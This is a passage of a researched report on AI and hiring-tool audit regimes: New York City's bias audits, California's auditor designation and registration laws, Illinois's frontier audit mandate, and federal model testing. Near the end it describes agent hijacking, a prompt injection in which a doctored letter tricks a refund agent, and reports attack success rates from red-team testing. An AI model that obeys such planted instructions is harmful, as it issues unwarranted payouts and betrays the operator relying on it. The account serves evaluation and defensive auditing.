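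The auditor must be capable of impartial judgement. It may not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and during the audit it may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. It needs no particular qualification. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that auditors do not need the city's approval and that the city keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Later laws in California and Illinois address who may audit.

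### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is arithmetic. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who move forward, and its *impact ratio* is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men get an interview, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. The auditor calculates ratios for the two sexes, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the fourteen combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. It may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

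For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity in who gets interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

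The city took this measure from federal practice, and DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses to enforce discrimination law. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is only a rule of thumb, since an employer can be within the law at 0.67 or in breach of it at 0.85. But an employer with a low ratio can expect questions and often has to justify the tool.

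Local Law 144 has no such threshold. One of DCWP's own sample audits, for an imaginary tool that scores "culture fit", gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33 and white men 0.47. The employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. Auditors therefore use the same metric as the federal framework, but a bad result has different consequences.

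The mismatch also gives employers a reason not to publish their audit results. An airline that posts a ratio of 0.67 gives evidence to the EEOC and to any rejected applicant who might sue, and no federal rule protects it for disclosing the ratio. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a federal or private lawsuit can cost far more.

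### Correct sums, misleading ratios

The rule lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and DCWP does not require those employers to be hiring for similar jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's guidance for not distinguishing between the impact ratio for one position and the ratio for the whole pool, although established employment standards do consider single positions. Pooling can hide disparities in individual positions.

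| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30 of 100 (30%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Customer service | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 46 of 120 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) | 0.93 |

Women advance half as often as men in each job, but the ratio pooled across jobs looks acceptable because most women applied for the job with more openings. New York copied the federal formula but did not require auditors to apply it to the same kind of data, so the test procedures do not match.

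Missing demographic data can also distort audit results. In DCWP's sample audit of a résumé screener, Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.84, but the table omits 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could range from 0.51 if none of them advanced to 1.27 if all of them did.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calculated such bounds for real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The paper concedes that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When it assumed instead that they resembled the known applicants, the figure dropped to 28 percent. The gap between the two figures shows how little some audits establish. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was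 missing for far more people than it was recorded for.

An auditor with too little real data may use test data, for which DCWP sets no requirements. About one report in six used test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so these audits tested that function rather than the hiring tool.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

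In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

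The study found no posted audit for 95 percent of employers, but it cannot show how many of them broke the law. An employer in this group may not use a hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, have an audit that it prefers not to publish, or have posted one where nobody can find it. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. They could count the employers that had complied but could not determine how many were required to.

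Fewer than one in twenty of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers don't publish every audit. Auditors told the same research group that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the study began. Some auditors also sell advice on reducing bias, so they benefit if clients think the problem is common, but their account is consistent with employers' incentive to withhold poor results.

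Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding, though it sounds much worse, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. Three of these are always 1.00 because they compare the most selected group with itself. If each of the other 20 had a 1 in 25 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 56 percent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio, often for a very small group, is therefore weak evidence against a tool.

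### The employer decides whether the law applies

Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' follow-up emails, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but employers can easily fall outside the law's definition by changing how they weight a tool's score. If an airline gives the score a weight of 40 percent, the interview 30 and experience 30, it needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If it gives the score and the interview 40 percent each, it can use the same software, with the same biases, without an audit, as long as it never lets the score overrule other evidence.

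New York City's law was meant to require outside checks, but it leaves room for self-certification. Although a third party performs the audit, the employer alone decides whether one is necessary. An employer that decides against an audit does not have to publish or file its reasons, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. The EU AI Act also lets providers exempt their own systems, but it requires them to document the decision and register the system.

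In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) trace the narrow definition to lobbying by employers and software vendors. Civil society groups had warned during the public consultation that the "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt.

There is a case for giving employers some discretion over whether the law covers them. Regulators often leave such decisions to companies, and an employer that gives a score less weight to avoid the law may also make the score less harmful. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use its tools for New York jobs at all. Wright and colleagues would still prefer to define the covered tools by their output, so that any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer says it uses the result.

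### Auditors who define their own job

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but not its design, and one compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly. They disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, some advised on reducing bias, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several did more than one of these jobs.

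Unlike ISO/IEC 42006, the city's rule does not expressly bar auditors from advising their clients. Two interviewees who sold advice still declined to call themselves auditors, because they thought auditors should not advise clients. Others thought working closely with a client improved the audit. In some early cases, another department of the employer did the audit, which the rule's ban on employment ties should have prevented.

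Getting the data was harder than calculating the results. The employer is responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to release them. Auditors also described people guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which DCWP forbids. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Another interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could select the rows of data that gave "stellar results", since the guidance barely mentions sampling. New York has no accreditor that could check for such practices.

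Auditors reported that the law led clients to document their tools and discuss them for the first time. This may prompt a careful employer to fix a biased tool, though the researchers could not measure whether hiring became fairer.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

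The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the public posting of results, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a firm that performs many of these audits. The findings show that two public bodies can read the same documents very differently. They do not show that half of the 32 companies broke the law, because the violations are only potential and one company may account for several. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it made little use of either.

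Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of companies with published audits, and the 32 names came from those lists. The department therefore reviewed only employers that had already published audits, and it did not check companies that had declared themselves exempt.

Otherwise, DCWP relied on complaints, which are a poor way to find violations that applicants cannot see. It had received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, nine never reached the department. DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would see little evidence if most complaints never reached it.

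### Enforcement since the review

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it could.

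Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. An investigation is therefore more likely than it was in 2025, when Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. But more investigators will do little about employers that have arranged their criteria to fall outside the law's definition, because those employers are complying. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

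The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, the federal framework behind the audits. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued one when the article appeared. New York's impact ratio would remain because the city's own rule contains the formula, but a ratio below 0.8 would lose much of its federal significance. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to abolish the EEO-1 report, a form on which employers count their staff by race and sex. The city's rule uses that form to define its categories, so DCWP may have to write its own definitions if the proposal succeeds.

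## California and Illinois: state approval of auditors and mandatory audits

New York City requires bias audits but does not approve the people who perform them. In 2026, California took up the approval of auditors, and Illinois took up mandatory audits. California will designate expert auditors, though no company will have to hire one. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year but will let them decide which auditors are qualified.

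Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status, *independent verification organization* (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency, which includes California's Department of Technology, will run both schemes.

### How an auditor becomes an IVO

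The enacted text of SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what applicants must submit, what criteria it will use to designate them, and how it will suspend or end a designation (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. A firm that wants to assess the airline's refund agent, for example, might have to explain in advance how it will try to provoke false refunds. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the firm can assess risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Clients may pay an IVO market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure to give a favorable result, though a lenient IVO could still win repeat business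 at a flat fee.

The law requires the agency to consider those four criteria but does not expressly require it to reject an applicant that falls short on one, so the agency will decide how demanding the approval process is. The law also sets no expiry date for a designation, whereas Singapore's accreditation of testers lasts twelve months.

The suspension procedures must cover failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. These grounds are sensible, but most such failings are found only if someone checks for them. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes to its governance, funding or application details. The report need not include its verdicts, so an IVO that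 had passed all 40 of the agents it examined could leave that out. The law also does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the IVO's tests.

### Aligning the state's criteria with existing audit standards

Private certifiers usually adapt their methods to public frameworks. SB 813 partly reverses this by requiring the agency to align its own procedures and criteria, "to the extent practicable", with existing professional and regulatory standards for audit and assurance. The agency must also consider what government bodies, standards organisations, auditors and AI companies have already published, and must accept existing reports and audits, where practicable, if they meet the law's requirements.

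The law does not name the standards. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for certifiers of AI management systems, is an obvious candidate, as are the accountants' attestation standards. If the agency borrows from them, a firm that ANAB has already accredited could reuse much of the evidence from its accreditation. But the phrase "to the extent practicable" lets the agency depart from any standard it finds unsuitable.

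This alignment concerns how auditors work, not how AI systems should behave. California's requirements could match the ISO/IEC rules for certifiers, but its test procedures are much less likely to match those of a government institute, because each IVO proposes its own. Unless the agency's criteria rule out weak tests, one IVO could test a refund agent with 300 polite conversations, another could spend a week attacking it, and both could keep their designation.

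### Which audits the register covers

AB 1405 requires the agency to open its register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a *covered AI audit* without registering. Both laws define such an audit as one "conducted to assess internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an earlier version of AB 1405 that covered only audits required by state statute. The enacted definition can also include audits that a company commissions voluntarily to check its own compliance, but it still excludes most of the certificates that AI companies advertise. The conclusions below are one reading of the definition, which the agency and the courts have not yet interpreted.

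| Work | Covered AI audit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a large developer's controls carry out the safety framework that California law makes it publish and follow | Probably | The controls are necessary for compliance with state law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification of the refund agent's seller | Usually not | The standard is voluntary |
| AIUC-1's quarterly attacks on the refund agent | Usually not | They test behaviour against a private standard |
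| A New York City bias audit | Probably not | It serves another jurisdiction's law |

When one audit serves two purposes, it will be hard to tell whether the certifier must register. AIUC-1 requires controls that keep one customer's data from reaching another, and California's privacy law may require some of the same controls. An unregistered certifier could argue that it examined them only for AIUC-1, so it may be able to avoid registration by changing how it describes its work, much as New York employers can reweight a score.

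### What registration requires

An auditor registers by supplying information and does not have to pass an examination. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says the auditor must list the California laws under which it works, any accreditations it holds, the standards it applies, and the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must also display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, and a customer who sees the number there may not know that the state has not tested the firm's competence.

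Registered auditors must then follow rules of conduct. They may not:

- audit a client if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence;
- evaluate controls or systems that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for that client;
- assign someone who held a responsible position in the audited work at the client within the past twelve months.

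Individual auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended that ban for twelve months afterwards. Under the final text, an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to go easy on the client.

California's ban on auditors evaluating their own work is narrower than the ban on advising clients in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006. A Californian auditor may recommend fixes and must, where appropriate, describe measures for correcting each deficiency. It would break the rule only by auditing something it had materially helped to build or run.

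The auditor's report must describe the scope, the results and the audit's limitations, including any evidence the auditor could not obtain. A description of limitations would have helped readers of New York's audits, many of which had gaps in their demographic data. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Accountants have a long-established disciplinary system that other AI auditors lack. An accountant subject to that system may still not know how to examine a language model, although the profession's standards do cover competence.

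Enforcement relies on reports of misconduct, as New York's relied on complaints. After receiving a report, the agency may investigate a registered auditor, and it can remove the auditor from the register after a chance to fix or contest the problem. AB 1405 also protects auditors' employees who report wrongdoing, and they are much better placed to notice it than job applicants are. The law sets no specific penalty for auditing without registration, although the state might be able to act under other laws.

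### The legal shield in the first version of SB 813

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the bill's original 2025 version, which would have given developers legal protection in return for certification. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certification from those that stopped meeting their requirements.

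The presumption was rebuttable, meaning the injured person could overcome it with evidence. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption's practical effect would have depended on how much evidence courts required to overcome it.

The main argument for such a shield is that it would create demand for certification, which costs money and which developers may not seek if they get nothing in return. A body that controls access to legal protection can also insist on safeguards that customers have no power to demand. The attorney general would have set minimum requirements for these bodies' plans and rules on their conflicts of interest, so developers could not simply have created a lenient certifier.

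The case against the liability shield follows from Edelman's finding on privacy seals. Suppose a successful lawsuit costs $500 million, and a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of losing one each year while a careless developer has a 5 percent chance. Their expected annual losses are $5 million and $25 million. If the shield cut those losses by 40 percent, it would be worth $2 million a year to the careful developer and $10 million to the careless one. If certification cost $3 million a year, only the careless developer would buy it for the sake of the shield. The certifier would then need to turn that developer away, but a certifier that developers choose and pay has a reason not to. If it certified the careless developer, the injured person would bear part of the cost.

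The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), it was next amended on 5 January 2026, when the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the private regulators with IVOs and dropped the presumption.

### The standards commission that California dropped

The January version would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate the IVOs. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that in June McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, announced that they would amend their bills to work together. By then the commission's proposed role had grown. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, it was to write two sets of standards for auditors, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard would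 have included criteria for a system's safety, reliability, security and robustness in operation.

On 24 August 2026, six days before the final votes, amendments removed the commission and its standards. The Government Operations Agency took over choosing IVOs, with working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Assembly then passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0.

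The change meant California no longer had to set up a new body and agree on what counts as safe, which is slow work, as the delays to the EU's harmonised standards show. But it also removed the part most useful to a buyer, the public safety standard. With that standard, an IVO's certificate could have meant that the refund agent met a test the state had approved. California had come close to settling what auditors should look for, but it left the choice largely to the IVOs. Designation now mainly shows that the agency considers the auditor competent.

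### What designation is worth

SB 813 states that no company has to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. It also does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system. Only one sentence of the legal shield remains. It makes the fact that an audit was performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

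This is a much weaker incentive than the presumption, and it can work against the company. If the refund agent's seller commissioned an audit, learned that doctored letters could trick the agent, and did nothing, the report could help the airline's lawyers more than the seller's. The sentence also does not require an IVO to perform the audit, so an audit by an ordinary auditor who followed the same standard might count just as much. Because the legislature removed the state's safety standards, it is unclear which standards the sentence will cover. They may be mainly standards for conducting audits.

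Designation may still be useful because buyers cannot easily judge auditors themselves, and the state would have examined a designated firm's methods and conflicts of interest. No one does this for auditors under New York's law. An airline could require an IVO assessment in its contracts, and an insurer could offer a discount for one. A future law could also require companies to use IVOs, which would already exist. Virginia's HB 797, which concerns a study of licensing, is at an earlier stage.

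However, demand for IVOs may never appear, as the Coalition for Health AI found with its laboratories. If few customers want them, good auditors may decide that applying is not worth the effort.

### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois creates demand for independent audits by requiring frontier AI developers to undergo them. Its SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California and New York also regulate frontier developers but do not require independent audits.

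The audit requirement in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to *large frontier developers*, which are companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The seller of the refund agent is almost certainly too small to qualify, but the company whose model it uses may be large enough. Each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

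Under the Act, a qualified auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Read literally, the Act does not require those experts to work on the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Illinois keeps no register of auditors, requires no accreditation and does not approve auditors in advance. The developer decides whether its auditor is competent, and the attorney general could dispute this only afterwards.

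| | California IVO (SB 813) | California registered auditor (AB 1405) | Illinois auditor (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state judge competence in advance? | Yes | No | No |
| Must any company hire one? | No | No, but only registered auditors may perform covered audits | Yes, every large frontier developer |
| What must the public see? | The IVO criteria, but no results | The auditor's details, but no results | A summary and a redacted report |
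| Key date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

A developer could hire a Californian IVO for its Illinois audit. But Illinois's first audits are due within a year after California's deadline for publishing its criteria, so there may be few or no IVOs to choose from.

### What the Illinois auditor can find

Illinois gives auditors stronger rights than most of the private schemes. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes, which protects secrets but makes it harder to check a complicated claim later.

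Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The audit provisions entitle state officials only to a redacted copy, so they may find it hard to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or conceals a failure.

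The main limitation is that the auditor measures each developer against a framework the developer wrote itself. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own safeguards. If a framework requires outside testing for biological weapons risks before every release and the developer skips it once, the auditor should report a material deviation. If the framework required only an internal review, the same release might comply. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, but a frontier developer at least has to publish its framework, so outsiders can criticise a weak one.

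The audit also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency and truthful statements. It does not have to cover the separate duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Unlike a bad result in a New York City bias audit, a bad result in an Illinois audit can lead directly to a penalty, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework is violating the law. The Illinois General Assembly capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have an audit, and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. Developers may worry more about having to publish a critical report.

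A developer can comply with the Illinois law by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. Those rules must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the Illinois audits or at least as strict, so a federal accord without such audits could not replace the state law.

### Supporters and critics

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, has backed state-designated verifiers through most of the bill's changes. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the January version. Fathom and McNerney's office describe the resulting bill as the first state framework of its kind, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

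Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both California bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill. The California laws do not require developers to buy anything, so supporting them would cost the companies little. Their support for the Illinois bill means more, because both will probably have to pay for the audits. They would also benefit if one state's audit requirement prevented several different ones, and each will still write the framework that its auditor applies.

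The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills. It argued that creating a state regime for AI audits while national and international standards were still developing could fragment the rules further. The clauses on alignment and on reusing existing reports partly address this concern, and no company has to use an IVO. The objection applies more strongly to the register, because an auditor from another state will have to register and pay an annual fee before it can sell a covered audit, regardless of its accreditation at home.

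The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises a different worry, that a badly designed system could fail in three ways. The Center, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, thinks effective assessment depends on eight conditions.

Audits can fail by missing the most important causes of risk. Illinois directs auditors to examine how developers handle serious dangers, including models that escape human control, but lets the developers decide how to look for those dangers. California lets the IVOs choose the tests, subject to the agency's approval. Audits can also fail by neglecting the harms that affect people most. Biased hiring software and wrongly refused refunds fall far below Illinois's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An IVO could examine either, but only if a company asked it to.

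The third danger is protecting AI companies more than people. California reduced it by dropping the presumption of reasonable care, and the Illinois Act preserves whatever duties companies have under other laws. The Center's companion explainer, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), notes that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts agree on little about the key risks. State approval cannot remove this difficulty. California's agency can check that an auditor is independent and employs capable people, but it will also have to judge proposed benchmarks that the auditor may be unable to show are reliable.

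## The White House accord and the unpublished federal testing framework

California and Illinois wrote their rules for auditors into public statutes, so anyone can read them and find the gaps. The federal government's review of advanced models is harder to examine. During 2026 it expanded voluntary testing by CAISI, part of NIST, and ordered a classified benchmark. It also drafted a framework for early access to new models, but the White House declined to publish the framework. Then, on 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to outside audits but does not settle who may perform them.

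### Government testing by agreement

CAISI's agreements of 5 May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI give it access that few private certifiers could expect. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers find out whether a model that refuses to write an attack program is unable to write one or only trained to refuse. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* adds that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

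On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified testing process and a voluntary framework. The process would measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

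The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, but the administration abandoned it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the order as "voluntary in form" but says it sets up substantial machinery. The government also had a stronger means of persuasion in export controls. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used them to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models became available. A developer aware of this may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

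### The framework that stayed secret

On 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft of the framework. Forlini found that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with selected companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

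In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, 2026). Another 27 organisations signed, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to read it before writing its own rules.

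The letter is the latest firm evidence that the framework was still unpublished. News reports on the accord three weeks later do not mention a release, but they were not about the framework, so its status after the letter is uncertain.

### What certifiers lose

As long as the federal framework's text is secret, an outside certifier can match it only at the lowest of the four levels, shared vocabulary. The certifier can use the term "covered frontier model" from the June order, but it cannot copy a hidden test or write requirements at least as strict as ones it has never read.

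Buyers also cannot check whether an auditor is exaggerating when it advertises a method "aligned with the White House framework", because the framework is unpublished. By contrast, the FTC could show that TRUSTe had skipped its annual reviews because the rules for TRUSTe's seal were public. Companies that saw the August draft might brief their own auditors, if confidentiality allows, but this would give those auditors an advantage over competitors without helping readers of their reports check the claim.

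Leaving the framework unpublished mainly hurts auditors of frontier models. The federal benchmark measures skill at cyberattacks, so the certifier of the airline's refund agent would probably learn little about false refunds from it.

### The case for secrecy, and ways around it

Forlini could not establish whether the White House kept the framework private for national security or for some other reason. There is a good security argument for hiding parts of it. If a benchmark uses software flaws that nobody has fixed, publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws to criminals. Developers could also train on published tasks, which would raise their scores without showing how the model handles new ones. If the exact threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid review could adjust a model to score just below it, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution just under the limit.

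This argument covers much less than the whole framework. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but does not call the voluntary framework classified. Knowing how a developer submits a model, how long the review takes and who protects the developer's trade secrets would not help anyone break into a computer.

The government could therefore publish its method and keep the test items secret. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation already grades models with unpublished data. A certifier would need to know what kinds of task the test includes, what tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how testers score them. The certifier could then write its own tasks to the same design. The match would be approximate, since one laboratory's tasks may be easier than another's, but outsiders could at least criticise the design.

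The government could also give some private auditors security clearance. The order lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which might cover auditors. Cleared auditors could run the government's actual test, so their procedures would match the government's. Their customers would still have to take the result on trust, and auditors who need the government's permission to stay in business might hesitate to criticise its test.

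A blind comparison would reveal less about the federal test. Suppose the NSA has assessed 40 models and designated 10 as covered. It could ask a private laboratory to classify the same 40 using the laboratory's own method, and then the NSA could publish only the score. If the laboratory identified 8 of the 10 and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 30, buyers would learn something about its accuracy, even though it had never seen the federal test. This would be evidence at the fourth level, agreement of findings. With only 10 covered models, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for the laboratory's detection rate would run from about 44 to 97 percent, so the comparison would have to continue as new models appeared.

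### Public guidance that certifiers can use now

Certifiers can use NIST's public taxonomy of attacks and its AI RMF without waiting for the framework. In January 2026, CAISI also published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, but certifiers still have to decide what score is good enough.

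A technical blog post that CAISI published in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, is closer to what the airline needs. It covers *agent hijacking*, a form of prompt injection like the doctored complaint letter that asks for two refunds. The institute tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, an open collection of simulated tasks that includes travel bookings. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest new one, written with British government testers, succeeded 81 percent. When the institute tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.

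Those figures describe an old model, but the method is still useful. A certifier that runs only well-known attacks, once each, will probably overstate an agent's safety. The institute released its additions to AgentDojo, so a private laboratory can copy the procedure, which is not possible with the AI RMF. The laboratory would need to add its own attacks, since sellers can prepare for the published ones.

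### The accord's four layers

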